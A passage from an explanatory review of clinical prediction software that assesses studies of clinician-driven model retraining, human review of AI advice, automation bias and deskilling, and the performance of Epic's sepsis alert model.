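|---|---|---|
| Real record | 0.076 | Not reported |
| Edited record | Not reported | 0.600 |

The missing score in the top row matters most. The injuries happened, and the next patient with both injuries and heart disease will have both on record. If the retrained model still scored the real record near 0.076, Jane would have corrected the error only for a record that describes a different patient.

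The case study doesn't test whether a doctor who read this record in June would have worried about the heart disease and ordered a scan, though that is plausible. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether RetainVis helps users solve problems, and they planned a long-term study with health professionals.

### Whether retraining improved the model

Kwon and colleagues also make the stronger claim that retraining on one or two patients improved the model's overall performance. They chose one patient the model had missed and one for whom it had raised a false alarm. With help from medical experts, they identified codes with too much or too little weight and corrected both patients' scores. The mean predicted risk in a test dataset then rose from 0.812 to 0.814.

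A higher mean risk is not evidence of better predictions. Adding 0.002 to every patient's score would produce the same rise without improving the ranking, and would make the scores less accurate if they were already too high. Even if the mean covered only patients who developed heart failure, the other patients' scores might have risen more.

A mean predicted risk of 0.81 would also be far too high if the test set resembled the team's data as a whole, in which about 9% of patients were cases. The test set may have contained only diagnosed patients, or the team may have mislabelled another measure. That measure could be average precision, on which RetainEX scored 0.818 in the main experiment. A rise of 0.002 in average precision would be an improvement, but a tiny one, and the team gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

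In a proper test, the clinicians would not know which patients later developed heart failure, because they could otherwise raise the scores of everyone who became ill. They would review patients who did and did not develop it, in realistic proportions, and decide which contributions to correct. The researchers would then freeze the retrained model and compare it with the original on patients whose data had not been used in training or shown to the clinicians.

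The researchers would have to count both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose the original model catches 40 of 50 cases with 95 false alarms, and the retrained one catches 43 with 125 false alarms. The hospital might have achieved the same result by lowering the original model's threshold. It would be fairer to set the thresholds so that both models flag the same number of patients, and then compare how many cases each catches. The researchers should also check calibration, which retraining can damage even when it improves how the model ranks patients by risk.

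### Using clinical knowledge while building the model

Clinicians can also contribute before anyone uses a model, when there is more time to test their suggestions. *DASS Good* (Wentzel, Floricel and colleagues, 2023) describes DASS, a tool for predicting the long-term side effects of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The radiation can damage nearby organs and leave patients with a dry mouth or difficulty swallowing. DASS sorts patients into groups by how much radiation selected organs received, and assumes the group with the highest doses is most at risk.

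The team's earlier, fully automatic searches had often selected as predictors the brainstem and the brachial plexus, a network of nerves that serves the arm. Clinicians objected that neither could be associated with the side effects being predicted. A dose to an irrelevant organ can still predict a side effect if it indicates where the tumor was, but a doctor who used the model to plan treatment might then protect the wrong organ.

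Data scientists operate DASS, and clinicians advise them. A map of the head and neck shows how adding or removing each organ would change the model's fit. To predict dry mouth, the group began with the parotid glands, the largest salivary glands, and then added the submandibular glands under the jaw and the soft palate. In one model, the hard and soft palates had identical effects, so clinicians decided which was more important.

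Three cancer doctors judged the resulting models favorably, and eight data scientists mostly rated the tool 4 or 5 out of 5. Wentzel, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) gave the predictions a more demanding test in *Multi-organ spatial stratification of 3-D dose distributions improves risk prediction*. They used records from 349 patients at one American cancer center to compare the DASS groups with standard models of radiation damage, which they refitted to the same data.

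| Severe symptom at six months | Patients affected | AUC, DASS groups | AUC, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth | 153 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Difficulty swallowing | 46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Excess mucus | 56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Voice problems | 14 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The DASS groups did better for all four symptoms, but an AUC of 0.60 is not far above chance, and Wentzel and colleagues call the overall performance relatively low. The best result, for voice problems, is based on only 14 affected patients.

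Even these results may be somewhat optimistic. The team used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into five parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other four. But they had already used DASS to choose the organs, apparently with data from all 349 patients, so the test patients had probably influenced the design. The comparison also can't isolate the value of clinical knowledge, because the two kinds of model use different methods as well as different organs. In a closer comparison, Wentzel and colleagues report that the DASS groups did better for dry mouth, choking and swallowing than groups that software produced without DASS.

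Clinicians' objections to the brainstem drew on knowledge that the data lacked, but expert review does not reliably catch a model's flaws. Wentzel and colleagues found that people often accepted the team's flawed models without skepticism unless someone pointed out the problems. They recommend displays that draw attention to outliers and to other possible explanations for a pattern.

### Correcting the training data

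Another approach lets health workers correct the data while the software fits the model. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built around a diabetes model trained on the records of 768 Pima women, members of a Native American people. The data contained many suspicious zeros, which an algorithm may treat as real readings. Someone with medical training knows that a living patient can't have a blood pressure of zero, so the value must stand for a missing measurement.

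Users could remove a variable, restrict its range or choose automatic corrections, and then retrain the model. In the main study, 70 health workers, many of them nurses or trainees, had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. Each saw information about the training data, about the model's reasoning, or about both. Of the 18 people who saw both, 16 improved the model's accuracy, a larger share than in either other group. This group also found the task more demanding.

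*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), a follow-up study, compared manual and automatic corrections among 74 health workers. Of those who made their own changes, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who chose from automatic corrections. Manual control did not significantly change how much people trusted the system.

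These results are weaker than they look because of how the researchers measured accuracy. In the EXMOS study, the accuracy shown on screen was calculated from the test data, and participants could keep trying changes and return to the best result. Some changes will raise accuracy on a particular set of patients by luck. Suppose each change has no real effect and is equally likely to raise or lower the displayed figure. After three independent changes, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

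The follow-up also let participants retrain repeatedly to maximize accuracy, and it reports no separate test on new patients. Its manual group did succeed in 71% of attempts, compared with 51% for the automatic group, so luck may not explain the whole difference. But a participant who found one good setting could make small changes to it and count several more successes. The researchers could settle the question by testing the models on a third set of patients, kept hidden until everyone had finished.

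Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a small group. EXMOS lets users exclude everyone over 80 from the training data. If few test patients are that old, overall accuracy might rise while predictions for them get worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues themselves warn that direct control over training data may introduce bias or overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for new patients.

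### Who approves a change

A mistake in a working model can affect every patient it scores. Several health workers in the EXMOS interviews were uneasy about making changes alone. One suggested that individuals propose changes and a responsible group of nurses and doctors accept or decline them. Bhattacharya and colleagues adopted this idea and recommended a panel of senior clinicians or medical researchers, a history of changes and an easy way to restore an earlier version. In a later paper, they added that AI specialists should share the oversight and that teams should test such systems on representative data before using them widely.

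Panel approval helps catch careless or medically absurd changes, but it can't replace testing, since experts may all find the same wrong correction plausible. Jane's request to give high blood pressure more weight would probably have passed such a panel, and nobody would have known how it would affect thousands of other patients.

A doctor who disagrees with a score rarely needs to change the model at once. She can overrule the score and order a scan, which helps her patient without altering anyone else's result. She should still be able to report her objection, since it may reveal a fault in the model. The hospital could also let her try a correction on a private copy. The version in clinical use would stay fixed until the developers had collected similar reports and tested a revision. This is slower than retraining in under a second, but it prevents two doctors from getting different scores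 for the same record because a colleague changed the model between their appointments.

If the software is regulated as a medical device, the hospital may not have the authority to approve a change by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, lets manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Changes that follow an authorized plan do not need a new application.

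The record of each change should state who proposed it and why, which codes or data it affected, the test results and who approved it. The hospital should also store the model's version number with every score. Restoring an old version fixes future scores, but it doesn't help patients who have already been sent home because of a faulty score. Staff can use the version numbers to find those patients and review their cases.

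## What clinicians do with scores and advice

A doctor who thinks a score is wrong can overrule it without changing the model. Whether this helps her patients overall depends on how often she overrules wrong scores and how often she overrules right ones. Researchers have measured both, mostly with medical images and written case descriptions. Clinicians usually make better decisions with software than alone, but in many experiments the software alone would have done even better.

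### What a clinician can add

The 70-year-old woman's record contains codes for bisoprolol and ischaemic heart disease. Her doctor may also learn that her ankles swell by the evening, that she has begun to sleep sitting up, and that she stopped taking the bisoprolol in March. RetainEX doesn't receive these three facts, though all are relevant to heart failure.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this advantage in the 1950s with an example that researchers still use. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a real medical case, a study of skin disease in which clinicians clearly outperformed one of the best models because they could use the patient's history and other information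 that the model lacked.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs where there are none. A doctor with extra information will sometimes overrule a correct score because of a detail that turns out not to matter, and these mistakes reduce the benefit of catching the score's errors.

### When review reduces errors

The argument can be put as a condition. Let *a* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the clinician puts right, and *h* the share of right outputs that she spoils. After her review, the error rate is:

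a · (1 − d) + (1 − a) · h

Without review it is *a*. Review therefore reduces errors only if:

a · d > (1 − a) · h

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They assume that the clinician corrects half of the wrong outputs (*d* = 50%) and wrongly changes one in 20 right outputs (*h* = 5%).

| Errors before review | Put right | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
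| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.95% | 5.45% |

The same clinician slightly improves on software that is wrong 10% of the time, but she makes the results worse if the software's error rate is below about 9%. In practice, *d* and *h* would probably change with the software. A more accurate model may leave only the hardest errors for her to find, which lowers *d*, but she may also trust it more, which lowers *h*.

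The condition weights every error equally, although a missed case of heart failure is usually worse than a needless scan. Whether it holds also depends on the group of patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software flagged 135, 95 of them wrongly. A doctor with the same *d* and *h* who reviewed only the flagged patients would cancel about 48 needless scans and two needed ones. That would be worthwhile even if the hospital considers one missed case as bad as nine needless scans.

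If she also reviewed the other 865 patients, she would find five of the ten missed cases and order about 43 needless scans. This second review does more harm than good if all errors count equally, and roughly breaks even if one missed case counts as much as nine needless scans.

### How often clinicians meet the condition

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a formal version of this condition and applies it to seven clinical datasets. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate *a*, *d* and *h* for each task.

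| Task | *a* | *d* | *h* | Clinician alone correct | Software alone correct | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
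| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than their first answers in all seven studies, but more accurate than the software alone in only three. In the other four, they changed more of the software's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from a study of seven orthopedists and 12 images, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

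Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers, and that more trust in the software would have helped them. In the knee study, clinicians who started with a wrong answer kept it in 238 of the 284 cases where the software was right. Those who started with a right answer gave it up in only 21 of the 223 cases where the software was wrong. The other three failures have the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues explain it differently, as a "dominance trap" in which strong software discourages people from correcting it. The clinicians may have had some reason to doubt the software, since all four studies used simulated advice instead of a working product.

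Larger collections of studies have found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of people working with AI in many fields, pooled 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

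Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied missing diagnoses) meta-analyzed 52 health care studies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in their analysis AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinician and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. A doctor's column in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, appears to describe the same analysis. It reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and that fewer than half of the teams did better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

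*Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of diagnostic support software, all of them on medical images. Of 107 results tested for statistical significance, 54 showed an improvement when clinicians used the software, four showed a decline and 49 showed no clear change. In the six studies set in conditions close to ordinary practice, 16 of 20 such results showed no difference. Half of the 37 studies had four or fewer clinicians, and disease was present in 44% of the typical test set, far above the rate in most clinics. A reader who expects disease in nearly half of the images may treat a warning differently from one who expects it in 1% of them.

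Very few studies test a score computed from a patient's record, like the one RetainEX produces. Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023), in *When performance is not enough*, found that research on kidney-transplant models mostly stopped once developers had validated the model. The team asked eight physicians to estimate transplant patients' risk of a serious infection, with and without a score, and called the results promising. But each physician assessed one set of patients without the score and a different set with it, so some of the difference in results could be due to one set being easier.

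### Imperfect advice in difficult sepsis cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on treatment advice. The experiment tested what intensive-care physicians do with a model's advice on sepsis when that advice is often poor. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

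For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and groups them by the treatment given. It recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate. Sicker patients tend to get stronger treatment, so this method can be confounded in the same way as treatment edits.

The team first compared the model's choices with those of the original doctors, using the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the model's choices were associated with better outcomes. But that advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or for whom very different treatments seemed reasonable, which are the cases where doctors most want help.

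The researchers then wrote six difficult cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating. The 228 physicians in the analysis each treated four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans. The team assigned them at random to one of three kinds of advice:

- a single recommended treatment
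- two or three options to consider, with the lowest predicted risk of death
- one to three options to avoid, with the highest predicted risk.

Every physician also treated one case, picked at random, with no advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
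| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no form of advice differed significantly from having none. The closest result was 56.3% with advice against 47.1% without (p = .077 after correction for multiple comparisons), so a real benefit is plausible but unproven.

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is more striking, but it partly reflects how poor the advice was. A physician who ignored every recommendation would presumably have made optimal choices about 47% of the time, which is also far better than following them all. The software was wrong about 68% of the time (*a* in the review condition), and almost any competent reviewer would improve on that.

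#### How physicians improved poor recommendations

Clinicians can accept advice, reject it, or follow it in part. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged treatments on a grid, with fluid along one axis and vasopressors along the other, and recorded whether each choice matched the recommendation, was one step away from it, or was elsewhere on the grid.

Physicians chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation on screen, and 8.0% of the time when they had no aid. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which suggests that some physicians relied on the advice without judging it.

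Other physicians adjusted the recommendation. The share who chose a neighboring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two shifts was, so the physicians were adjusting poor advice more than good advice. They often kept the advice on fluids and changed the advice on vasopressors. After a poor recommendation, neighboring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

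A few comments suggest how this happened. Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me". A doctor who had settled on a plan and then saw a different one might have reconsidered the case and chosen something between the two.

Moving toward a bad recommendation only helps if a better plan lies near it. In these six cases, one often did. But if the model had recommended a large dose of fluid for someone who needed fluid removed, moving one step toward its advice could have made the treatment worse. The experiment does not show how often that would happen in practice. The panel's ratings are also a substitute for the outcome that matters, whether patients would have survived.

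#### Why options to avoid did worse

The team had hoped that less direct advice would leave physicians more room to think. A warning against one to three plans leaves at least 11 others, so it gives little help in choosing. It can also steer physicians away from the right treatment. When the list of plans to avoid was poor, physicians chose plans on it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for those without aid. Twenty-three participants said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

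When shown a list of options to consider, physicians moved toward the listed plans whether or not the list was good. Several disliked seeing conflicting suggestions, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation worked better because it was easier to understand and left more attention for the patient. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure attention.

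An earlier project by several of the same researchers supports the idea that advice affects more than whether doctors accept it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information, including unusual facts about the patient and what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information affected different parts of their reasoning, such as resolving a contradiction or considering an alternative. Researchers who record only whether doctors followed the advice will miss these effects.

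### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. It lowers *d* because the clinician accepts errors she would otherwise have caught. In the worst case, she abandons her own correct judgment.

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a randomized trial to measure automation bias, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

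Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points. The training evidently did not prevent the drop. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

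*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. Correct advice reportedly made a right decision ten times as likely, which must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. This is a concern for risk scores, because a doctor can re-examine an X-ray but has no quick way to check whether a risk of 0.30 is right.

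Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, including an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) shown alongside what they believed was a computer's rating. When that rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists were also correct about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

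The effect also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated readings that wrongly identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

#### Explanations and a biased model

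Designers once hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognize a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI models used were deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model, and for a biased model these could be medically irrelevant.

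| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanation recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highlighted areas are a crude kind of explanation, and the image models in this experiment could not describe their reasoning in words. Counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance somewhat more clearly among therapists judging stroke survivors' movements, but that study was tiny.

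### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also give too little weight to software that is better than they are. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which a model ranked images more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Giving them the model's output did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the output too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, and it did harm when the model was uncertain.

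*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without access to GPT-4, a language model, in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. Toma and Yusupov point out that the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access to the model evidently did not always ask it the right questions or believe its answers.

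A trial that encourages clinicians to trust software may therefore both reduce neglect and increase automation bias. Designers have to measure *d* and *h* together, because a change that improves one can easily worsen the other. They also need to measure what happens to patients after the diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance and few measured patient outcomes.

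### Loss of skill

The review condition treats *d* as fixed, but a clinician who relies on software for years may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time, she wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs, and the share of errors she catches falls from 50% to 30%. The error rate after her review would rise from 9.5% to 11.5%, above the software's own 10%, so the hospital would do better without her review. Most experiments last only an hour or two, too short to detect such a change.

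The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

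If doctors had lost skill, they would miss growths whenever the software was unavailable. But the study was observational and didn't include centers that never used the software for comparison, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, gave the result more weight. In a commentary published with the study, he called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

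Another figure from the study supports Osmani's caution. In the later period, examinations that used the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Randomized trials have usually found that such software raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. It would also fit a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

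The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose such a practiced skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was off, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse. The study also did not cover trainees, who could fail to acquire the skill at all. A stronger study would randomly assign centers to introduce the software early or late and test doctors without it at regular intervals.

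### Remedies

#### Judging before seeing the score

If a clinician records her own estimate before the software shows its score, the score can't shape her first impression. Randomized evidence that this improves decisions is weak. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2026), a trial with 70 clinicians, compared two orders of work. A language model gave its opinion on a case either before or after the clinician did. In both orders, the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each view.

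In this trial, accuracy averaged 85% when the model gave its assessment first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group.

Reviews disagree about whether clinicians should judge a case before seeing the software's output. Vasey and colleagues found that studies more often reported improvements when clinicians judged first. The 52-study analysis favored simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the output alongside their own assessment, over a sequential hand-off. Both reviews compare studies that also differed in other ways, and "sequential" can describe a hand-off in which nobody makes two independent judgments. Judging first can also leave errors uncorrected. In five of the seven studies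 that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, all of which had clinicians judge first, those who started with a wrong answer usually kept it even when the software was right.

Recording a first judgment is still useful in practice, at least for a sample of patients. A hospital that stores the clinician's first estimate, the software's output, her final decision and the eventual diagnosis can work out whether review is helping, and whether errors come from trusting the software too much or too little. Without the first estimate, it can calculate *d* and *h* but can't tell what the software changed.

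#### Showing evidence for and against

A display could list the facts for and against a diagnosis of heart failure side by side and leave the conclusion to the doctor. This should make a weak case easier to notice. Campagner and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which software presents alternative hypotheses or marks where its output is unreliable, but they did not test it.

Tests with clinicians have covered only related designs. The summaries in Everett and colleagues' trial set out points of disagreement, but the trial had no version without them, so their effect is unknown. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, randomly assigned physicians to different kinds of advice. A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% over no advice and by 9.7% over a comparison of several possible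 diagnoses. Together with the sepsis experiment, this suggests that showing doctors more alternatives does not necessarily improve their reasoning. Neither study included a balanced list of evidence for and against one diagnosis, so that remedy still needs a direct test, which should include wrong advice because persuasive reasoning for a wrong diagnosis could make automation bias worse.

#### Showing advice only on disagreement

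Software can also show advice only when it differs from the clinician's judgment, which saves time and makes each warning more noticeable. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes a related arrangement in which software would handle the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing advice only when they were unsure. The proposal follows from his team's findings, but it would give no help to a doctor who is confidently wrong.

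Radiologists in Germany's breast-screening program already use a disagreement warning. If a radiologist marks a mammogram as normal and the software rates it highly suspicious, a warning prompts the radiologist to look again. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared results for 463,094 women. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests. This is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases, but the study can't isolate the effect of the warning, because radiologists chose when to use the software and it also labelled images it classified as clearly normal.

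Whether such warnings would suit other tasks depends on how often the software is right when it disagrees with the clinician. In the colorectal study analyzed by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians and software disagreed on about 24% of the video clips, and the software was right in only 42% of those disagreements. Most warnings would have been wrong, and doctors might soon have learned to dismiss them. In the endoscopy study of bleeding, the software was right in 68% of disagreements. Warnings also can't help when both the clinician and the software are wrong, which happened in 13% of the colorectal clips. The lack of a warning could then do harm, because a doctor who knows how the system works will take it as agreement.

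## How harm arises when a score decides

The lack of a warning does the most harm when no clinician would otherwise examine the patient. If a hospital treats every score below the threshold as an all-clear, a patient with a falsely low score goes home and nothing prompts anyone to look again. A score can also do harm when a clinician signs every decision but has little freedom to disagree, or when doctors' belief in a prediction of death makes it come true. Harm can also arise when a rule disadvantages a group of patients in a way that no single case reveals.

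### Patients who never trigger an alert

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

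Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The rounded counts in the table are based on that 18%.

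| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Among patients without an alert, 95% did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients. The absence of an alert therefore lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

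These figures count the software's misses, not injuries. Michigan's clinicians were looking after all these patients and presumably recognized many of the 1,709 cases themselves. The misses would be far more dangerous in a hospital that relied on the alerts and watched its other patients less closely.

Epic's results were better partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so part of its score reflected what doctors already suspected.

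#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

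This is a real improvement, but at those thresholds the model still missed 40% of the cases it scored, and it could not score every patient. In the first hour of a visit, its scores are unreliable unless complete blood count results are available. The team therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff could tell without software. Still, a display should make it obvious when a patient has no score, because staff could easily mistake a blank for a low risk.

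The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

The number of alerts also remained a problem. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

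Some misses may have been impossible to count in either study. In the 2026 comparison, a patient qualified as a sepsis case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis both the software and the clinicians overlooked would not appear in the data as a case, so the miss would not be counted.

Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version, and that more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one. The 2021 results are therefore out of date for Epic's current product, but not for hospitals that still use the old version.

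### Advice that may work as a decision

A person can approve every decision and still have almost no influence over the outcome. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer, patients and their families allege that this happened with a program called nH Predict. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

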